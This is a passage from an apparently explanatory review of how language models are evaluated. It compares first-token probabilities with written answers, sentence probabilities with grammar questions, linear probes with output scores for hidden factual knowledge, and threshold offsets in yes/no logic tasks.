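| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Gemma 7B could answer half the questions in writing, but it appeared close to guessing when judged by the probabilities of its first letters. In this case, the probabilities understated its ability.

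The written answers also held up better when the question was changed. *Look at the Text* reordered the options and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model always picks the same one. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 for first-letter answers and 0.68 for written ones. For Mistral 7B, which usually starts with the letter, both were 0.52. The first-letter method does worse partly because Llama 2 opens with a space and Gemma often opens with "Answer:". Reading the letter one or two tokens later helped a little, but the written answers were still more robust.

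Some of the disagreement in the first paper comes from refusals. On opinion surveys, Llama 2 7B declined to answer about half the questions, and a model that refuses a question regardless of the order of the answer options counts as perfectly consistent. It also refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero, while the first-letter method still produced a score. Which result is better depends on what the tester wants to know.

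*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a study of how models begin their solutions to school maths problems, gives a reason for caution with newer models too. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995, yet it solved almost as many problems when it was forced to start with a less likely one. In the base model, the share of correct solutions fell from 70% with the most likely opening token to 55% with the twentieth most likely. The evidence is indirect because these tokens were openings rather than option letters, but it shows that a very high first-token probability may reflect little more than a habit of phrasing.

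Song and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding "My answer is" after the question and reading the probabilities that followed. The answer then comes at the point where the probabilities are read, but the model can't refuse or reason first. Of the three wordings in Hu and Levy's sentence comparisons, only the complex one ended with a similar cue, "Answer:", so reading the answer too early could explain part of the weakness they found with the other two. Early reading is probably less of a problem for Flan-T5, since Wang and colleagues note that the older T5 models were good at starting with the option label.

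### Where sentence probability falls short

Measuring the probability of a whole sentence avoids this objection because there is no reply to misread, but that probability depends on meaning as well as grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why comparing the sentences within a pair can still work.

They treat a sentence as an attempt to express a message m, which the speaker gets right or wrong. Let ε be the small chance of an error and K the number of different errors that could occur. If other messages contribute little, the correct sentence s and a version s′ with one error have these approximate probabilities:

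P(s) ≈ P(m) (1 − ε)

P(s′) ≈ P(m) ε (1 − ε) / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K / ε. The probability of the message cancels, so the comparison reflects only the error. If the sentences express different messages, the comparison also reflects how probable each message is. For example, GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

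The theory predicts that no probability cut-off will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a mixed collection. Hu and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B. The models got about 80% of matched pairs right, but when all the sentences were pooled, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another, so a model that needs the comparison lacks an ability people have. Hu and colleagues reply that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap in any model that predicts real text well, since its probabilities must also reflect meaning. This explains why probability fails on single sentences, but it doesn't show that the model can judge them by other means.

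*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on model activations to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probe did this more accurately than sentence probability, both on matched pairs and on single sentences, and a probe trained on English also worked on other languages. A model's activations therefore contain information about grammar that a sentence's probability obscures.

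Sentence probability also works poorly on text that a model would be unlikely to write. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on emphasis. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The test used 282 such pairs, each with the emphasis marked in eight ways, such as capitals or bold type.

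Comparing sentence probabilities was more accurate than guessing in every model, and more accurate than asking questions in the smaller ones. But in the three larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence was better was much more accurate than comparing probabilities. The best result was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B. Questions also did better in Qwen3.5 27B, though less clearly. All of these models are well below the 70 billion parameters at which questions had overtaken probabilities in the study by Song and colleagues. The tasks differ, but newer models seem able to answer such questions well at smaller sizes.

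Pasternak suspected that assistants rarely emphasise words unprompted, which makes the probabilities of sentences with emphasis unreliable, while a comparison question only requires the model to read them. To test this, he replaced the usual markers around the stressed word with random strings of symbols. Accuracy based on probabilities stayed above chance in every model, but it fell more than accuracy on the comparison questions. Comparison questions significantly outperformed probabilities in twelve cases, up from five.

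Asking models for a yes-or-no verdict on one sentence at a time worked badly throughout. A fixed tendency to say "Yes" can't explain this, because Pasternak counted a pair as correct if the yes-minus-no margin was higher for the good sentence than for the bad one, which cancels any constant bias. The difficulty may be that a model that sees only one sentence has to guess what sort of fault the tester has in mind.

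### Which measure to use

For a small model, or one without assistant training, comparing sentence probabilities is usually a better way to measure grammar than asking questions. The sentences compared must differ in little besides the error, and the text should be of a kind the model might produce. A wrong answer to a grammar question is weak evidence about such a model's grammar.

It is also worth asking recent instruction-tuned models of around 12 billion parameters or more to compare the two sentences, in both orders. This may be the more accurate method on unusual text. Neither method should count as the true measure by default. Pasternak suggests that probabilities test something like production and questions test something like comprehension, in which case a model could be better at either.

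The written answer is the right thing to score when the aim is to predict what users will see. The probability of an option letter is a convenient substitute only for models that reliably start their answers with the letter, which a tester can check by first comparing the two measures on a sample of questions.

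## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not write

In the grammar tests, the model compared sentences it was given. To answer a factual question such as "Who wrote this novel?", it has to produce a name itself. It may give a wrong name because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it. People usually assume the first, but the written answer looks the same in both cases.

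Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to tell these cases apart with a definition of knowledge that applies to both outputs and activations. By their measure, three open models had about 40% more factual knowledge in their activations than in their outputs.

### Earlier probes for truth

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Collin Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Hadas Orgad and colleagues later reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer but write a wrong one.

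Critics questioned whether such probes detect truth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) criticizes Azaria and Mitchell's test data for including statements like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model could reject simply because nobody writes such things. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes failed on negated versions of their training statements, according to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

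Gekhman and colleagues add that a probe may succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty, which a model can represent without representing the right answer. They therefore compare different answers to the same question.

### Knowledge as a share of pairs

Take a question q, a set A of correct answers (such as "NYC" and "New York City") and a set B of plausible wrong ones, in this case other places. A scoring function S uses the model to give every answer a number. The score for the question is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that S ranks the right way round:

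K_q = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| × |B|), for a in A and b in B

K is the average of K_q over different wordings of the question. The stricter K* is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, so ranking even one wrong answer above a correct one makes K* 0.

K is close to an AUC calculated separately for each question, except that a tie counts as a failure. Like an AUC, it isn't affected by a threshold offset.

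A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it may also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

### Questions, candidates and scores

The researchers took facts from Wikidata, an online database, about whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these four relations because each question normally has only one answer and it is hard to guess. This gave about 1,700 test questions for each of three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

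Each model gave one greedy answer to every question and 1,000 more sampled at a temperature of 1. In 64% of cases the database's answer wasn't among them, so the researchers added it. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, then judged each candidate against the database. Exact text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because models word them differently. The judge missed almost none, according to a human check, though for product manufacturers about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

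The team tried three external scores. The first is the probability of writing the answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, as for sentences in the grammar tests. Each extra token makes this product smaller, so the second score takes its nth root, where n is the number of tokens. For the third, P(True), the prompt shows the model the question and a proposed answer and offers "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" relative to "B".

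The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. For each question, the greedy answer was the correct example, and a wrong answer sampled at temperature 2 was the incorrect one.

This rule is meant to keep the probe from doing well by detecting which questions are familiar to the model. If the training set had included questions the model couldn't answer, most wrong answers would have come from unfamiliar questions and most correct ones from familiar questions, so the probe could have relied on familiarity. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether other training sets cause this problem.

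### The Volvo B58

One test question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave the candidates these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
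| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8.

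With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with the fourth, "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 8/8 and its K* is 1.

The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would reject all six answers. Its perfect score also depends on ranking "Volvo" slightly above "BMW Group", at 0.080 to 0.065. Because "Volvo" appears in the question, a crude rule that favours answers sharing a word with the question would also get this question right. The example illustrates the measure well, but the averages over all the questions are much better evidence.

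### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. (A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a relative gap of 40%.)

P(True) was the best external score in every case. The models were better at checking an answer than at giving a correct answer a high probability when they had to write it. This gap can be measured without access to activations. It was particularly large for Llama, which is why the probe added relatively little there.

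For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the database's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in those 1,000 samples. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The judge's data for marriage questions contain about 311,000 wrong answers to about 1,400 questions, an average of more than 200 per question. Ranking 200 wrong answers and one right answer at random would put the right answer first about once in 200 tries.

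The probe's practical gain was modest. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average, and letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, an average relative improvement of 12%. Choosing the sampled answer by plain probability gave 22.3%. The comparison leaves out P(True), so some of the probe's gain may have been possible without looking inside the model.

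The probe reached 32.0% when the correct answer was added to the candidates whenever it was missing, which is a relative improvement of 52.7% over greedy decoding. This measures how much the models lose by never generating the correct answer. The method can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the answer.

A large gap in K doesn't mean that a probe will make a model much more accurate. Gemma had the largest gap, but its accuracy rose only 4.4% when the probe chose among its sampled answers. Llama had the smallest gap, and its accuracy rose 14.9%.

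### Whether the comparison is fair

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions, but the external scores involved no training. P(True) used a single prompt without worked examples. The researchers removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe can't have just memorised the answers, but it could still have learned what a good answer in this dataset looks like. Its correct examples all matched a database entry word for word, while its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce stranger text.

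Training a classifier on the same examples, using only the text of the answers or another model's activations, could test for this. Gekhman and colleagues report neither control. A classifier that relied only on familiar wording probably couldn't pick one name out of hundreds of ordinary names, but familiar wording might account for part of the average gap.

P(True) can do well when the model is given solved examples. Haller and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B six of them before asking whether simple statements were true, and P(True) and two kinds of probe all reached an AUC of at least 0.96. With scores so close to the maximum, the test could hardly have shown a gap between P(True) and the probes.

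The experiment also cannot establish hidden knowledge as defined, because an internal score would have to beat every external one and the team tried only three. A classifier trained on all the logits would also count as external. The logits are z = W h, where h is the vector of final-layer activations. Because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of activations, one can normally solve for h. Any linear probe on the final layer could then be rewritten as a linear function of the logits, so nothing it finds would be hidden. Taken literally, the definition therefore allows a linear probe to find hidden knowledge only in earlier layers.

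It is safer to conclude only that a trained probe beat three ordinary ways of using the outputs. On a logic task, Villuri and colleagues found that most of a similar gap was already present in the logits.

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may not be measuring knowledge specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to make this prediction from the question alone, using either the model's own activations or another model's. On full sets of factual questions, the other model's activations worked about as well for two of the three models tested. One reason is that any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. On questions where only one of the two was right, the model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% for facts, and none for mathematics.

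This supports the idea that activations contain information specific to the model's own memory. But the inputs to these probes never included a candidate answer, so the result doesn't show how much of K is specific to the model.

A probe may also detect successful recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall. If Gemma firmly associates "B58" with BMW, a probe that detects only recall could still rank BMW first. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't fully remove this problem, but the probe's success on answers the models never wrote suggests that it did more than track their strongest association.

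Finally, K is supposed to average over different wordings, but the experiment used only one per question to save computing time. Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements became harder to separate in the activations as typos, unusual word order or translation made the text less like what the models had seen in training. They trained new probes on the altered text, so the failure of old probes on new text doesn't fully explain the decline. K might well be lower for unusual wordings.

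### Recognising an answer and recalling it

The probe and P(True) are both given the answer to assess, but to write the answer, a model must find it among everything else it could say. Similarly, people can fail to remember an actor's name but recognise it at once when somebody else says it.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models only the first token of the answer. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and excluded one-token answers. Given the first token, each model corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors on English questions. Random first tokens made the models less accurate.

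The first token of an answer is also a hint, since anyone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris. To control for this, the team gave four of the models either the right first token or one from another question with the same type of answer, choosing pairs of tokens that the model had considered about equally likely. The models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. They seem to recognise correct starts to some extent, but far from reliably.

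Letting the models reason without any hint gives better evidence that they had the facts. Of the questions Llama 3.1 8B got wrong until it was given the first token, it answered 77% correctly in at least one of 16 sampled attempts with reasoning. For the 70B version, the figure was 62%.

This suggests that an answer might never appear in 1,000 samples because the model very rarely produces its first token. But this explanation may not cover the most extreme cases. When the right first token ranked below the model's top thousand, supplying it fixed fewer than a third of the errors. Searching over possible first characters without knowing the answer helped Llama 3.1 8B only a little, because its confidence was usually still higher for its own wrong start.

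### Larger models and other kinds of evidence

All three models in the original experiment were small by current standards. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using only the models' written output. Three of its authors also worked on *Inside-Out*, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as encoding a fact if, after reading the part of the article that leads up to the fact, it could supply the fact in more than half of eight attempts. To count as knowing the fact, it had to pass four questions, two in each direction. For example, it had to say where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

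GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could reason first, they still failed on 11–12%. In models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Since each fact takes only one step to state, the researchers think reasoning mostly helps the models recall what they have encoded.

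They also gave the questions as multiple choice. For nearly all the models, reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to write the answer, but no harder when they could choose it from a list. As with P(True), the models could recognise facts they had trouble producing.

The test for encoding is lenient because a passage of about 100 words narrows down the possible answers, even though the team tried to remove facts that could be guessed. The test for knowing is strict because a model fails it by missing one question out of four. Both choices widen the measured gap between encoding and knowing, but they do not easily explain why reasoning led the models to write many answers that they had failed to give directly.

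Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems to be available only in a model's activations. If so, much of the gap found with probes is ordinary underelicitation, and a tester could reduce it without access to the model's internals.

Further training can also help. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, led models to reliably recall facts they had rarely produced before. The method works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer, so it is unlikely to help with the 7.2% of questions in *Inside-Out* for which none of 1,000 samples contained the right answer.

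Researchers can also check whether a fact appeared in a model's training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public. For rare facts, it reports a probe score of 84% and an answer accuracy of 54%, with a smaller gap in larger models. The two figures measure different things, so the 30-point gap doesn't show how much knowledge is hidden.

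Their comparison with unseen facts is more useful. Without worked examples, linear probes scored 71–83% on material from the training data and 51–64% on later events. This suggests that the probes depend on what the model has learned. The researchers had removed any later event that one of the models could answer questions about, which probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

A model's internal signal for the right answer may not determine its output. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Both signals were present in the activations, but they often disagreed. The model's choice was easier to read, with probe accuracy often above 90%.

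Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the K measurement on larger models. The most useful version would give P(True) the same labelled examples as the probe, include a classifier trained on all the logits, and let the model reason before answering. If the probe still perfectly ranked many facts that the model never wrote, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

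## A model that separates valid from invalid conclusions and always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, 1,200 logic problems and asked each time whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. The model always answered "yes", which was correct for exactly half of the problems. But the margin of "yes" over "no" in its outputs ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, and a probe on its activations reached 0.964.

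For the factual questions, it was hard to tell whether the 40% gap arose because the outputs lacked information or because they were used poorly. This is easier to tell with a yes-or-no task, because the final activations determine the margin, and the forced answer depends only on which side of zero the margin falls.

### One edit between true and false

The problems come from an existing corpus, probably the one in *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), which examines how a model's activations change as it reads a proof. The corpus has 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written on 20 topics, such as software. The topic changes the words but not the logic.

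For each of these 600 proofs, Villuri and colleagues paired the true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit. In 527 cases the edit reversed the claim, for instance by adding "not". In 46 it replaced one thing with another from the premises. The other 27 swapped items between the two halves of a sentence. For example, "The application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" (CI is software that tests programs automatically) became a sentence in which the module builds and the application is marked as tested. A model can't detect a swap like this by looking for an unfamiliar word.

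A language model made these edits under strict instructions. Its style might have given the false conclusions away, so the team also generated 503 more with fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to those too.

Reordering the two options in the prompt made no difference. When the researchers reversed the question, so that "yes" meant the conclusion did not follow, the model said "no" 40 times, but its accuracy fell to 38%. Of those 40 answers, 32 were about false conclusions, for which "yes" was now correct. The model had apparently ignored the reversal and said "no" mostly where that would have been correct under the original question, so even its written answers showed a faint trace of the ability to separate valid from invalid conclusions.

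### Testing the probe on unseen structures

The 20 versions of a structure share their logic, so a probe trained on some of them might classify the others by their structure instead of their validity. The team therefore trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, and selected layer 18 each time. The probe classified 89.8% of the trials correctly, and its AUC was at least 0.90 on every structure.

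A probe could still do well by detecting which conclusions sound odd. To measure this, the researchers removed the premises from the prompt and trained a new probe, which reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises included. Much of the signal is therefore in the conclusion itself, especially when the edit is a negation, where the probe without premises reached 0.933. On edits that swap who does what to whom, it reached only 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. These swaps are the best evidence that the model compares the conclusion with the premises.

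There were only 46 of them, though, all in the additional set. Reversed claims make up 88% of the false conclusions in the main test, so the headline figures depend mostly on an edit that plausibility can help detect. The paper gives the margin's AUC only for all edits together, which makes it hard to say how much of the 0.887 reflects logic.

The network must compute some of the signal, because the probe's AUC rose from at most 0.60 through layer 4 to about 0.95 by layer 16. Word overlap between the conclusion and the premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642.

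### An offset of 4.6 standard deviations

Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4.0, 3.6 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.2, 2.3 and 2.1 (invented numbers). All six margins are positive, so the model answers "yes" six times and gets three right. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The six margins have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.68, so the threshold offset is 3.0 / 0.68 = 4.4 standard deviations.

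Subtracting 3.0 from every margin gives 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2 for the valid conclusions, and 0.2, −0.7 and −0.9 for the invalid ones. The model would now get four of the six right. Subtracting 2.5 instead would get five right, but a tester could only know that by looking at the correct answers.

Qwen3-0.6B's real margins look similar. All 1,200 are positive, and their mean is 4.6 standard deviations above zero. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that in signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages of two groups, divided by the spread within a group. The criterion is where the observer puts the threshold. Psychologists would say that the model has reasonable sensitivity and an extreme criterion.

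If the margins in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, d′ determines both the AUC and the best accuracy that any threshold can achieve:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

best accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The margins have a d′ of 1.72, so the AUC should be about 0.89 and the best accuracy about 81%.

The best direction that Villuri and colleagues found with a probe had a d′ of 2.28, so the model's own direction achieved 75% of that separation. Some information is lost because the "yes" and "no" rows of the unembedding matrix don't point in quite the best direction. The offset loses far more, because it makes the model answer "yes" every time, so the answers carry no information about validity.

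### Moving the threshold

The team then found the cut-off that gave the most correct answers on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one. The cut-off was about 2.93 every time, and it raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. At a margin of 2.93, the model gives "yes" 95% of the probability and "no" 5%. Sampling its forced answers at a temperature of 1 should therefore produce an occasional "no", somewhat more often for false conclusions.

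Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well. This takes no labelled examples, so the improvement can't come from teaching the model anything about logic. But it requires a batch of problems and the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid, which testers have but ordinary users don't.

An older method, described in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), tries to estimate the bias by measuring which answer a model favours when the input is placeholder text with no content. It then corrects for that preference. With a 175-billion-parameter model and no worked examples, this raised accuracy at sorting news articles from 43.9% to 73.9%. On the logic task, the method reached only 55.9% accuracy, and its estimate of the bias varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder text. Qwen3-0.6B's bias towards "yes" seems to depend on the input containing an actual argument.

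The correction doesn't transfer well between prompts either. A cut-off fitted to one wording scored 77–83% on another wording with a similar offset, but 63–75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. The tester has to estimate the cut-off again for each prompt.

### What worked examples change

Worked examples might teach a model the task, or they might only shift its threshold. Villuri and colleagues separated these effects by measuring margins on the same 1,120 trials with and without four examples.

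| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset (standard deviations) | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Positive margins | 100% | 52.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The offset disappeared and the AUC hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from the threshold. The examples also reordered the trials somewhat, since the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79 rather than 1. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold could achieve with the original margins.

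Examples can also move a threshold to the wrong place. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when a model grades other models' answers, the labels on its worked examples can bias its verdicts. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that examples that all have the same label can make a model's answers collapse, and that a shortfall of 40 percentage points remains after calibration.

In other tasks, examples also improve the ranking. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Sixteen labelled examples reliably improved the ranking of short chat messages in 8 of 11 conditions, while two examples hardly helped. The models may have had more to learn in this task, because the features that mark AI writing differed between collections of texts.

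### Three ways to lose an answer

Villuri and colleagues give three reasons a model's answers might carry no information, and propose using the margin and a probe to tell them apart.

| Reason | Margin | Probe | Predicted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks well, but lies on one side of zero | Ranks well | Moving the threshold, directly or with examples |
| Misalignment | Close to guessing | Ranks well | Only methods with access to the model's internals |
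| Absence | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | None |

Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic problems is mostly miscalibration, with a little misalignment. To test whether their method can also detect a missing ability, the team gave the model a task with no surface clues. Each prompt describes an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The prompt then states a final position, which the model has to classify as right or wrong. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so false positions as a group look exactly like true ones. A probe given only the stated position scored 0.500.

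The model again answered "yes" to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. Villuri and colleagues count this as absence, meaning that the model can't follow a path that long without writing anything down. The result is reassuring about the method, because a probe that could find a signal in anything would have found one here, with 1,600 trials to learn from.

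The experiment does not show that no repair would work, because the researchers looked for a linear signal before the model had done any written reasoning. Long reasoning improved results on the logic problems, so a model that writes out the ant's position after each move might well get the answer right.

A bad threshold may not explain most of the gap on the shorter paths, of two or three moves. The margin scored 0.587 on these and the probe scored 0.704. The margin's gain over 0.5 was therefore about 43% of the probe's, compared with 83% on the logic problems. When a model can only partly solve a problem, the threshold may account for the smaller part of the loss.

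### Larger models and ninety prompts

The offset had almost vanished in the larger Qwen3 models.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced answer | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scored lower on logic than the 4B model when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no", and the researchers marked these wrong. It got 93.7% of the others right. When the models were forced to choose, accuracy rose with size. The 8B model's formatting problem has nothing to do with the threshold, and a tester could find it by reading the replies.

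The offset was there before post-training. The 0.6B base model had one of 2.6 standard deviations, with a margin AUC of 0.91, while the 4B base model had almost no offset.

The gap between probe and margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, and the confidence intervals for the larger models only just exclude zero. The probe was trained on labelled examples and the margin was not, so a difference this small could come from that training. Villuri and colleagues also report that the probe gave the right verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than the model's, or about 22 problems, so it must have got about 30 wrong that the model got right.

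The team tested five models with three phrasings, four sets of answer words and two orders of the options to see how far the threshold explains sensitivity to wording. The three sets whose words had a suitable meaning gave 90 configurations. Across these, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew in either direction (rank correlation −0.93), and it was no better than guessing when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations.

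Part of this correlation is built in, because any ranking gives useless answers if the threshold is far enough off. The models also differ in offset and ability, which could strengthen the correlation. Comparing prompts within each model is more informative. Rewording the prompt changed accuracy two to eight times as much as it changed the margin's AUC. For the 4B model, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points when each prompt had its own threshold. Most of the apparent change in ability between prompts was a change in the offset.

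### Rankings that point the wrong way

In the other 30 configurations, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, for example "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin AUC was 0.03. That is a nearly perfect ranking in reverse, so the model separated valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letters to them.

Changing the sign of the six invented margins lowers the AUC from 8/9 to 1/9, and no cut-off then gets more than three of the six right, so a new threshold can't help. A tester who noticed the reversal could swap the letters. This takes a few labelled problems and no access to the activations, so reversal doesn't fit any of the three categories.

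Laubrock makes this point against the threshold account, using statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the models answered "False" almost every time. The AUC of their answers, converted from d′, was about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus. A better threshold would recover part of the loss in OLMo 2 but none of it in Apertus.

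Laubrock also trained probes on statements without "not" and applied them to the negated ones. In both models, the probes scored false negated statements above true ones. The models' usual signal for truth seems to reflect whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, fixed most of the problem in OLMo 2 and all of it in Apertus. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B did not have it. How often a bad threshold causes the errors therefore depends on the model and the task, even among models of similar size.

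The rival explanation is that the model bases its answer on the wrong direction in its activations. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* found that probes outscored the answers of two 7–8B models by about 20 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On most tests of school and university knowledge, the difference was below one point. In the later layers, the directions that predicted the correct option were nearly at right angles to those that predicted the model's choice, which suggests that the models were using the wrong directions to answer.

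One of its results looks more like a threshold problem. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer to only 13–27% of them, while the probes gave it to 38–51%. Adding a constant to the logit of that option might close much of the gap. Villuri and colleagues point out that earlier work left out comparisons with the model's own margin, and without that comparison it is hard to say which explanation is right.

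### Visible answers and loose labels

Villuri and colleagues began with a more common design, in which the model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is correct. The probes seemed to work, but a classifier trained on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, did better on the 4B model's answers. When two stronger models judged correctness by a strict standard, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe had 0.818. Adding the activations to the ten features did not improve the predictions.

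The explanation is that these small models often fail by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, so anyone can see that the answer is bad. Even before the model wrote anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe.

Loose labels can make a probe that detects length appear to detect correctness. If an answer counts as correct when it contains enough keywords from the reference answer, longer answers tend to count as correct more often. The probe will still appear to detect correctness on new structures, because the labels there have the same flaw. When the judges' verdicts replaced keyword labels, the share of answers labelled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and different predictors performed best.

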